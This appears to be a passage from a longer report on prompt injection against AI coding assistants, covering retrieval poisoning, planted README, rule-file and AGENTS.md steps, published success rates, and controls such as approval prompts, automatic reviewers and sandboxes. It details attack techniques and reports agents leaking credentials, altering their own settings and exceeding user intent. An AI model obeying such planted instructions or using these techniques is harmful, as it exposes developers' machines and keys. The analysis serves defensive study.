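
That is about 15% of the models, not the chance that a given search ends in a payment. The figure depends on which models Zscaler chose and doesn't measure how often developers' assistants came across the pages. An assistant also needs a way to pay, which fixing an import error doesn't normally require. The campaigns still matter for the first factor because these attackers had already gained a place in the rankings, without needing to register with a documentation service or find a company's key.

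### How a ranked index chooses passages

Many assistants also search indexes of documents or code, built by the vendor, the user's employer or the assistant itself. These indexes often store an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The assistant computes an embedding for the query, compares it with the stored ones, and returns the k most similar passages, where k is a fixed number such as 3 or 5. This is called top-k selection.

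Cosine similarity is a common measure of how similar two embeddings are. For embeddings scaled to length 1, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Say that the query about the missing charting function has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the library's upgrade guide has (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The other values below follow in the same way from invented embeddings:

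| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the query | Rank without the forgery | Rank with the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade guide | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Forged page | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | – | 2 |
| Release notes | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| Installation guide | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| Page on colour palettes | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | 4 | 5 |

With k = 3, the assistant originally receives the upgrade guide, the release notes and the installation guide. After the attacker adds the forged page, it ranks second and the installation guide drops out. With k = 1, the assistant would have received only the upgrade guide, and the attack would have failed. However, a low k can also exclude the best answer to a question, since that passage does not always rank first.

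The size of the index gives little protection, because the attacker competes only with the few passages closest to the query. Adding a million more pages about colour palettes wouldn't move the forged page down, since only passages with a similarity above 0.94 can do that.

Top-k selection also returns k passages even if none is a good match, unless the program sets a minimum similarity. If the library had no upgrade guide, the forged page would have come first even with a similarity of 0.81. Gaps in the genuine documentation therefore make an attacker's work easier, and they occur on the subjects that an assistant most needs to look up.

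### The two conditions of PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of attack on question-answering systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up passages and gives them to a model along with the question. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds passages to the database so that the model will give that answer.

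Each added passage must be similar enough to the question to rank among the top k (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its context (the generation condition). These conditions correspond to the first two factors in the formula for P(action), with a false answer in place of an unwanted action.

The researchers built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. If the attacker can't see how the retrieval system works, the first part is the question itself. In the example above, an exact copy of the query would have a similarity of 1. The second part contains the false information, which a language model writes and the researchers test on a model before using it. Adding this part usually lowers the passage's similarity to the query, as with the forged page's 0.94, so a more persuasive passage may be less likely to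 reach the model.

In experiments on databases containing millions of texts, attacks using five malicious passages per question succeeded about 90% of the time. The systems normally retrieved five passages, so the attacker's passages could fill every place, leaving no genuine passage to contradict the false answer.

These were 2024 models answering short factual questions, so the rate should not be applied to today's coding assistants. The attacker also knew the exact question, whereas developers can phrase a request in many ways and an assistant usually writes its own search query. Error messages and function names make the query easier to predict because they tend to appear in it unchanged. The more lasting result is that a handful of forged passages can rank high enough to be retrieved, however large the database.

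### Poisoned code in the index

The same approach works for an index of code. An assistant may search the index for an example of how to query a database or check a password, then write new code based on what it finds. CodePoisonRAG, an attack published in September 2026, targets this kind of retrieval by planting insecure code, with no instructions to the model.

The retrieval condition is much the same as for text, because planted code must also resemble what the developer is asking for. The generation condition differs because the model only has to use the code as an example, which is why it was retrieved. It doesn't have to obey an instruction or accept a false answer to a question. If the example leaves out a security check, the new code may leave it out too.

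The renaming attack by Štorek and colleagues also worked without instructions, but it required commit rights to the project. An attacker who targets an index only needs to get code into one of the collections the index is built from. That may still require an accepted contribution if the index covers a company's private code, but publishing a repository may be enough if it takes in public repositories.

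The assistant writes the flaw into the program as part of the requested work. It doesn't have to run a suspicious command while the developer is at the keyboard, so approval prompts for commands may never appear. The flaw can stay in the program after the session ends, until a reviewer, a security test or an attacker finds it.

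## Why the model follows a forged result, and how often

Once a forged result is in the context window, the attack's success depends on the second factor of the formula, the probability that the model follows the result. Published tests put this probability between 0% and more than 90%. The tests used different models, planted texts and programs around the model, and working out how much each of these matters takes some work.

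### One sequence of tokens

Before each call, the program around the model converts the whole context into a sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where the developer's message ends and where a tool result begins. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one and adds it to the end, and the model calculates again. The developer's request to fix report.py and a sentence on a retrieved page are both part of this calculation, so either can make a particular tool call more likely.

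Database designers solved a similar problem by keeping instructions and data apart. A program can send the database a query with gaps in it, then send the values separately. The database has already settled what the query does before the values arrive, so it can't treat anything a visitor typed as a command. A language model has no equivalent step. The special tokens are just more input, and the model has to learn in training that instructions inside a tool result carry no authority.

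A program can stop outsiders from inserting special tokens by converting any imitation into ordinary text. An attacker then can't use them to fake the end of a web page and the start of a developer's message. But the words on the page still reach the model, and its response depends on what it learned.

According to SuperAlign's summary, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has cautioned that changes to models alone may never eliminate prompt injection, because the design of today's models doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Both statements are about whether resistance to prompt injection can be guaranteed. They don't imply that models often follow forged instructions, since a model can learn to resist them very reliably without doing so every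 time.

### Instructions that the developer wants followed

A coding assistant sometimes needs to follow instructions in retrieved text. If the charting library's upgrade guide includes steps to install a compatibility package and run a migration script, a developer who wants the import fixed also wants those steps done. Ignoring all instructions in retrieved text would be the simplest habit to train into a model, but it is better suited to an assistant that summarises email, because a summary rarely requires carrying out the requests in an email.

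Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "Trusted Executor Dilemma" in *You Told Me to Do It*. They argue that agents cannot tell malicious setup steps from legitimate ones and so follow both, and that distrusting documentation would impair the work people use agents for. "Cannot" is too strong, since the agent in their tests refused some of the planted steps, and how hard it is to tell the difference depends on the step.

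Suppose an attacker adds a step to a forged upgrade guide for a charting library. If the step deletes all the project's code, a model can reject it without knowing anything about that particular library, because no charting library needs that. A step that uploads the project's settings to a diagnostic service is harder to reject, since some products do collect such data. A step that installs the attacker's own package is the hardest because, as with the setup guide in the second section, genuine instructions normally include installing packages.

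*Exploit Brief*, from the research organisation AI Now Institute, demonstrates an exploit that uses a step of this inconspicuous kind against Claude Code and Codex while they search a project for vulnerabilities. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex ran on GPT-5.5. The attacker hides the step in the README, the text file that introduces nearly every repository. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agent takes the script named there for part of the job and runs it without a warning or an approval prompt. In an earlier case, a library's own maintainer planted a blunt instruction to delete all the code, and Claude Code stopped it.

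Assistants also follow documentation that nobody has tampered with, even when it leads somewhere unsafe. Many websites publish files called llms.txt that present their documentation to language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of 8,265 such files. In 120 of them, each on a different site, researchers found names of packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of these names and published packages that would contact their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted it. A few dozen more followed, and records of which programs had started the installations showed that Claude, Codex and another agent, Hermes, were involved.

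These installs happened on real corporate networks, so they are stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration that assistants act on what they read in documentation. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many assistants read the files and installed nothing. The assistants also had no malicious instruction to detect, since the files were genuine and merely contained a package name that anyone could claim.

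### Wording and placement

Kao and colleagues built a benchmark called ReadSecBench to measure how often an agent follows a planted setup step. It contains 500 README files from real repositories, 100 for each of five programming languages. An annotator added a malicious step to the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others judged whether it looked plausible there. The researchers then had an agent install the software. The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each published result is the average of three random draws of 200 files.

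The paper gives success rates of up to 85%, counting an attack as successful only if private data reached the researchers' server. These rates therefore combine the second and third factors of the formula, because the agent had to accept the step and nothing could prevent it from being carried out.

Direct orders succeeded most often, about 84% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. Suggestions worked less well and led to more refusals. According to its logs, the agent tended to skip steps that looked optional. Requests in the name of the team or of company policy fell in between. Direct orders may have aroused little suspicion because installation guides consist largely of them.

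Moving the instruction to a linked file made the attack more effective. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 91% for instructions two links away from the README, higher than the 85% in the paper's abstract. The rate fell beyond two links.

A smaller experiment varied the malicious action as well, with only seven trials for each combination. Three of its seven actions show the pattern:

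| Action | In the README | One link away | Two links | Three links | Four links | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a file through an application | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Copy a file to a server by command | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Send a file by email | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

With so few trials, the difference between six and seven successes is not meaningful, but the gap between email and the other two actions is too large and consistent to dismiss. All three actions send the file off the machine, yet the agent usually refused only email. Kao and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat messages to people as risky, but not equivalent file operations. This fits the benchmark results Vaughan described, in which models resisted obviously harmful actions far better than subtly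 harmful ones.

Kao and colleagues also suggest limiting agents to one level of links, which they think would greatly reduce the danger with little downside. Their own figures give little support for this, because an attacker who can put the step in the README, or one link away from it, already succeeds almost every time with an upload.

The programming language, the step's position in the file, and the share of the file it took up made little difference. A single planted line in a long guide could work as well as a more conspicuous one, so an attacker needs to change very little of the genuine documentation.

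### Would a person notice?

Kao and colleagues gave 15 people three altered README files each and asked them to mark anything that needed clarification, revision or removal. None identified the malicious step as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader noted nothing abnormal, and in 18 they mentioned only grammar or awkward phrasing. In the other three, the reader vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate.

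The researchers chose this task to imitate ordinary reading, and it shows that the steps don't stand out. But it is weak evidence about a security review, since nobody asked the participants to look for attacks. They were aged 23 to 30, from one European university, and some came from fields such as robotics and management information systems. The sample is also small. Even if one person in six would normally notice the step, there is about a 6% chance that nobody in a group of 15 would.

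The same study tested whether language models can spot the planted step when asked if a README is safe. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the files with a malicious step in the text and none of the harmless ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the agent in the main tests, flagged only 30% of the malicious files. When the step was in a linked file, GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 30% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to zero. All the published rates are multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten files.

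Kao and colleagues conclude that none of their detectors is reliable, but GPT-4o did better than that suggests on steps in the README itself, even with a one-line question that the researchers regard as a minimum. So a model can sometimes recognise a malicious step when its only job is to judge the text. An agent in the middle of an installation has a different job, and the planted step looks like part of it.

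### The program around the model

An older experiment shows how much the result depends on the product as well as the model. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a test called AIShellJack to attack two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They prepared 314 malicious instructions, based on a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and planted them in rule files, which are coding guidelines that developers often download from the internet and add to their projects. They removed words such as "steal" from the instructions and presented each one as a debugging step that had to come before any other work.

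Across five projects, Cursor ran matching commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests when it chose the model itself. On one of the projects, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Editor | Editor chooses the model | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 83.4% | 69.1% | 76.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | – | 52.2% | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instructions in about 77% of tests in Cursor but only 41% in Copilot. Each figure comes from 314 tests, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude was more resistant than Gemini in Cursor but less resistant in Copilot. Each editor adds its own system prompt and tools, which may explain these differences. An attack success rate reported for a model alone can therefore mislead a developer who uses that model inside a particular assistant.

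These rates are high partly because of the study's design. Both editors could run any command without asking. The simulated developer also told the editor to refactor the project "according to" the rule file, which gave the file an authority that a search result normally lacks. Liu and colleagues counted partial matches between the planted command and the command the editor ran as successes. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes had carried out the malicious action in full. If the same share holds for the top rate of 84.1%, the editor carried out the full action in about 75% of those attempts.

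The success rate varied with the kind of action here too. Attempts to gather information about the machine succeeded in 91.1% of tests, and attempts to send data out succeeded in 55.6%. Developers' own tools gather such information all the time, so commands that gather it look the most ordinary.

Kao and colleagues found that the program can also stop an attack after the model follows the forged instruction. The agent OpenDevin located the private file, wrote the right command and tried to run it, but its isolated environment blocked outgoing traffic. The third factor in the formula was therefore zero, even though the model had followed the instruction. To measure the model's behavior alone, the researchers ran a simulation with four models and counted attempts to call a function that would have leaked data. The rates ranged from 46% to 79%, so the high figures in their main test were not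 limited to one model.

### Files that assistants are built to obey

The highest recent figure comes from Forever Security, which sells protection for coding agents. In October 2026 it published an investigation that began with an AGENTS.md, a project instruction file, on a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package, and Forever's software stopped the installation. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* gives the details.

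Nobody knew how the file had reached the computer, but the researchers showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. When they opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it ran the attacker's package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Codex also changed its own settings so that every later session on the computer would run the attacker's command. Codex follows instructions in such a file only if it trusts the folder, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there.

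For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to change its settings, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway. The change would send Claude Code's requests and the user's login token to the attacker's server. Claude Code complied about half the time. With a captured token, the researchers could take over the user's account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code within the same session.

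The two rates don't measure how much safer one product is than the other, because the files contained different instructions. But the researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool. Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts or the model versions.

The text's style seems to have mattered. The model refused a short request to install a package but followed a 13-kilobyte file that read like routine engineering guidelines. That file was also a project instruction file, which gave it more authority than a search result.

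The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, go too far in concluding from this that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. A vendor could choose not to load instructions from a folder that any website can add files to.

Issues are another kind of text that developers tell assistants to act on. Singh, Yang and Chen, at Concordia University in Canada, turned six issues from two open-source projects into 696 malicious variants, and 79% of the attacks in their study succeeded, according to Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026). A developer who asks an assistant to fix an issue wants it to act on the description, but hasn't told it to obey every sentence there. An issue therefore has more of the developer's authority behind it than an ordinary search result, but less than a rule file.

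### Near-zero rates

Other tests have produced very different results. VentureBeat, citing company figures, reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases.

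An attack that fails in every trial may still have some chance of success. If it worked 1.5% of the time, 200 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. A low score may also not hold in a later test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes coding results for Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts when it reasoned before acting and 17.44% when it didn't. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacks had become stronger, but the scores alone don't show which.

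Claude Opus 5 was released in July 2026, and its system card reports results from a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that the benchmark grew out of. In the competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

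The benchmark has 28 new scenarios, covering coding, computer use and other tool use. In each, the attacker tries to make the model do something harmful and irreversible, such as leak private data or destroy files. Anthropic and its partners chose 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

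Among the other models, the rates within 15 attempts were 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%.

Anthropic ran these tests and has an interest in the result. But it tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the public versions of its competitors' models may have had some, so that part of the design didn't favour Claude. The choice of attacks could have favoured either side, depending on which models the attackers had practised on. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because the attacks came from a competition that included that model.

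Sol has the best score in Anthropic's results but the worst of the three models in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The ranking evidently depends on the attacks and scenarios, which is a reason not to choose between products based on small differences in one table. For direct attacks typed into a chat, Sol's failure rate was only about 0.05%.

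### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For Opus 5, p is 0.002 and n is 15, so the result is 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The observed rate was 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. Still, the gap is small, and it would be weak evidence by itself. The same calculation for other models makes a stronger case:

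| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The observed rate is lower each time, which suggests that success is concentrated in some cases. For example, an attempt might work 6% of the time in one of 30 equally common situations and never in the other 29. The average success rate for one attempt would then be 0.06 ÷ 30 = 0.2%. With 15 attempts, the attacker would succeed in the vulnerable situation 1 − 0.94¹⁵ = 60% of the time, so the average rate would rise to 0.60 ÷ 30 = 2.0%. These invented numbers reproduce both results for Opus 5, though other patterns would too.

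An older benchmark shows the same thing over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for very strong attacks of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100.

The coding tests in the Opus 5 system card show that successful attacks were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. An automated attacker called Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. Shade broke into 13 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if each attempt had an equal and independent chance of success.

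Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but almost a third of the scenarios had a weakness that an attacker could find with enough attempts. The rest were safe even from a persistent attacker. Filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them reduced the success rate to 0.18% of attempts and the number of vulnerable scenarios to 4 of 40.

The same reasoning applies to the first section's estimate that a 1.5% risk per task grows to 78% over 100 independent tasks. If an assistant is vulnerable only in certain situations, a developer's risk could be much lower than 78%, or higher, depending on how often those situations arise in their work. An attacker who publishes a forged page needs only some of the developers the page reaches to be in one of those situations.

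### How both ends of the range can be right

Set side by side, the tests that found high rates have a feature in common:

| Test | What the assistant or agent ran on | Where the planted text was | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Setup guide for software it was installing | Up to 85% |
| Liu and colleagues | Models from 2025, in Cursor and Copilot | Rule file the user told it to apply | 41–84% |
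| Forever Security | Codex | Instruction file in its working folder | Over 90% |
| Forever Security | Claude Code | A different instruction file | About 50% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | Tool results in mixed tasks | 0.2% per attempt |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tool results in mixed tasks | 3.1% per attempt |
| Shade coding test | Claude Opus 5 | Tool results in coding tasks | 0.56% per attempt |

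In the first four rows, the attacker put the instructions where an assistant would normally find something to follow. The tests in the last three rows cover more varied material, and the attacker seeks harmful actions that may have little to do with the user's task.

Better models explain part of the difference. In the Shade test, when the models did not reason beforehand, 17.44% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.29% against Sonnet 5, with the same attacker and scenarios. The two academic studies with high rates used models that are now at least a year old. But Forever's study and the one from Concordia are recent, so the age of the models can't be the whole explanation unless those researchers used old ones.

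The setting can matter as much as the model. The attack success rate against Claude Mythos 5 was 0.45% in the coding test and 29.7% in a browser test, again without additional safeguards. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks and placed them in web pages, some in screenshots. The same model could therefore rank near the top or the bottom, depending on the test. No attack in the browser test succeeded when Anthropic's input filters and its check on outgoing actions were both on. That result reflects the whole product, including its limits on actions, rather than the model's own resistance.

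The measured success rate also depends on how researchers choose their attacks. In the public competition, which included everyone's failed ideas, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 4.7% of the very strong attacks in the older benchmark. Models may get better at resisting a fixed set of attacks as developers train against similar ones. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, should be harder to resist. Shade is adaptive, but in the coding test it had adapted its attacks to earlier models before researchers used it against Opus 5. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better. But real attackers usually don't know the victim's exact set-up and can't try 200 times unnoticed.

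Companies also publish different measurements. VentureBeat compared their documents earlier in 2026 and found that Anthropic reported tests in four settings, with repeated attempts in some. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 had a single score for known attacks in one setting, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Security companies have the opposite incentive from model developers, because alarming figures help them sell protection. Tenet, which reported the 85% figure for forged Sentry reports, is a security company. But academic studies also found high rates, so commercial interest can't explain all the high rates.

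How well the planted text fits the task is probably the most important difference for forged documentation, but it has the least direct evidence. No two results above differ only in fit. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that models are more likely to follow text that fits the task. Codex refused a short request but obeyed a long, dull document, and Kao and colleagues' agent uploaded files readily but seldom emailed them. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model in the Shade coding test without safeguards, yet it was among the models that the AI Now Institute targeted with an ordinary-looking step in a README.

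Rates of 0.2% and 0.56% are therefore poor estimates of how often a model would follow a forged upgrade guide whose malicious step looks like part of the upgrade. The 85% rate is also a poor estimate because it comes from an older model. Running the ReadSecBench files against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside real coding assistants, with the same permissions for each, would give a much better estimate.

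## From an accepted instruction to an action on the machine

The third factor in the formula, P(executed, given followed), is the chance that the program carries out the tool call a model requests when it follows a forged step. Five kinds of control can lower it:

| Control | How it works | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The program shows the developer a request and waits for an answer | Requests that the developer recognises as wrong | Requests that look routine, and any the program doesn't ask about |
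| Command allowlist | Listed commands run without a prompt | Unlisted commands, unless the developer approves them | Anything that a listed command can do |
| Sandbox | The operating system confines a command to certain files and connections | Changes outside the project folder | Damage inside the folder, and actions by tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Network limit | Commands can reach only approved addresses | Traffic to and from unknown servers | Misuse of an approved address |
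| Credential scope | The assistant gets no keys, or keys with narrow permissions | Theft of keys it doesn't have | Misuse of the permissions it does have |

### How carefully developers read approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't show how many prompts they read, since most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands that a careful developer would also approve.

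The same article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support a new default that replaces most prompts with an automatic reviewer. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code, though they knew someone was evaluating them. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still approve more than half of them.

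People did better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who had to approve actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were prompted about (40.3%). They may have done better partly because supervision was their main task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done.

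In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the assistant's code. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of incidents or worrying practices, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Awareness may not have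 caused this difference, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Neither survey used a representative sample, and respondents may overstate how careful they are. All these studies measured clicks, missed dangers or self-reports, and none observed whether developers read the prompts. Still, the evidence is good reason not to rely on an approval prompt to stop a forged step.

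Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in real products are of the least informative kind, a bare command on a single line. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

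### A repository with no malicious code

A demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's network for investigating AI vulnerabilities, goes a step further, because the harmful part isn't in the script either. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. It then did the following:

1. It read the setup notes and installed the packages they listed.
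2. It tried to use the project and got an error message, which named a command for initialising it.
3. It ran that command, which started a setup script.
4. The script fetched a value from an internet record under the attacker's control and ran the value as a command.
5. This gave the attacker an interactive session on the machine, with the developer's own privileges.

The terminal showed only two ordinary lines about initialisation. A script that runs whatever it downloads is a familiar warning sign, so Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that every file in the repository would pass review is generous. But an approval prompt at step 3 would have shown only the initialisation command, and a legitimate project could use the same one. The attacker could also change the fetched value at any time without touching the repository.

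Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that assistants show developers everything a command will run, including scripts and anything they fetch. Showing the script is easy enough. To show what it fetches, the assistant would have to download the content first and then run that same copy, because otherwise the attacker could supply a harmless version for the preview and a malicious one for the run. With a longer script, the assistant often can't determine what the script will fetch until the script runs.

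### Allowlists and automatic reviewers

An allowlist saves the developer from approving the same command repeatedly, but it identifies commands by name, which gives little information about their effects. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow shell commands by June 2026. About 5% of users had a rule allowing any command at all. Another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which can run any program they are given, so in practice these rules are nearly as broad.

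Package installation commands can also run an attacker's code, even though they seem safe to allow. In NVIDIA's tests, the coding editor Cursor blocked a direct attempt to inject a command through a GitHub issue, but then installed a malicious package from a pull request. The package ran its hidden code during installation.

Rules that judge one action at a time can also miss harm that an attacker spreads over several actions. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces always worked without a limit on the total, and a limit stopped it every time.

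An automatic reviewer tries to judge the effect of an action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model examines each risky request before the program executes it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the developer's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the tool results. A forged page can therefore mislead the assistant, but its text doesn't reach the reviewer directly. Auto mode also disables allow rules for interpreters, because they would let commands skip the review.

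Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. A human check after the automatic one would therefore have helped less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests, probably because both tended to miss the same commands.

Some of the best evidence on what a reviewer adds comes from a test Anthropic commissioned of a competitor's product. Trajectory Labs ran indirect prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. With full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% under Codex's automatic review. The review therefore seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. For Anthropic's own models, the success rate fell from 0.09% to zero, a change too small to show much about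 the reviewer.

Consent is harder for a reviewer to judge than danger. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer could likewise take "Get this project running" as consent to 0DIN's initialisation command. Auto mode's default rules block code from outside repositories but treat the current repository as trusted, so the outcome in that case is hard to predict.

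### Limits that don't depend on judgement

A sandbox restricts what a command can do without anyone having to judge its purpose. When a command tries to open a file or a connection, the operating system compares the path or address with fixed limits. Forged text can change what the model requests, but not how the operating system checks it. The third factor is therefore zero for any action outside the limits, provided that the limits are correct and the assistant can't alter or bypass them.

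In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary task instructions. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 attempts. The injection came through the user's prompt, so Claude had every reason to treat the instructions as the user's own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft. Those limits would also stop a forged search result from causing the same theft, since they apply wherever the instruction came from.

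Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the project folder, and it denies network access by default. Those permissions are enough to edit and run report.py, but the network block should have cut off 0DIN's attacker, whose session needed an outgoing connection. However, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run without the sandbox. Microsoft's documentation for its VS Code editor says that its sandboxing covers supported processes but not every tool.

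Attackers can also use an approved address in ways the developer did not intend. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, needed access to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher's attack used a file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

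Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. A coding assistant with access to a code host has much the same weakness, because the host serves both the team's private repository and an attacker's public one. The limit therefore has to cover the account or repository as well as the address.

The easiest way to protect credentials is to keep them away from the assistant. Cowork leaves the user's credentials on the main system and gives its virtual machine a limited token for the session, which Anthropic can revoke separately. An attacker who steals the token gets much less than the user's full access. But while the token is valid, the assistant can misuse the access it grants. For example, if the token allows writing to one repository, the assistant can put bad code there.

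### When the assistant can edit its own limits

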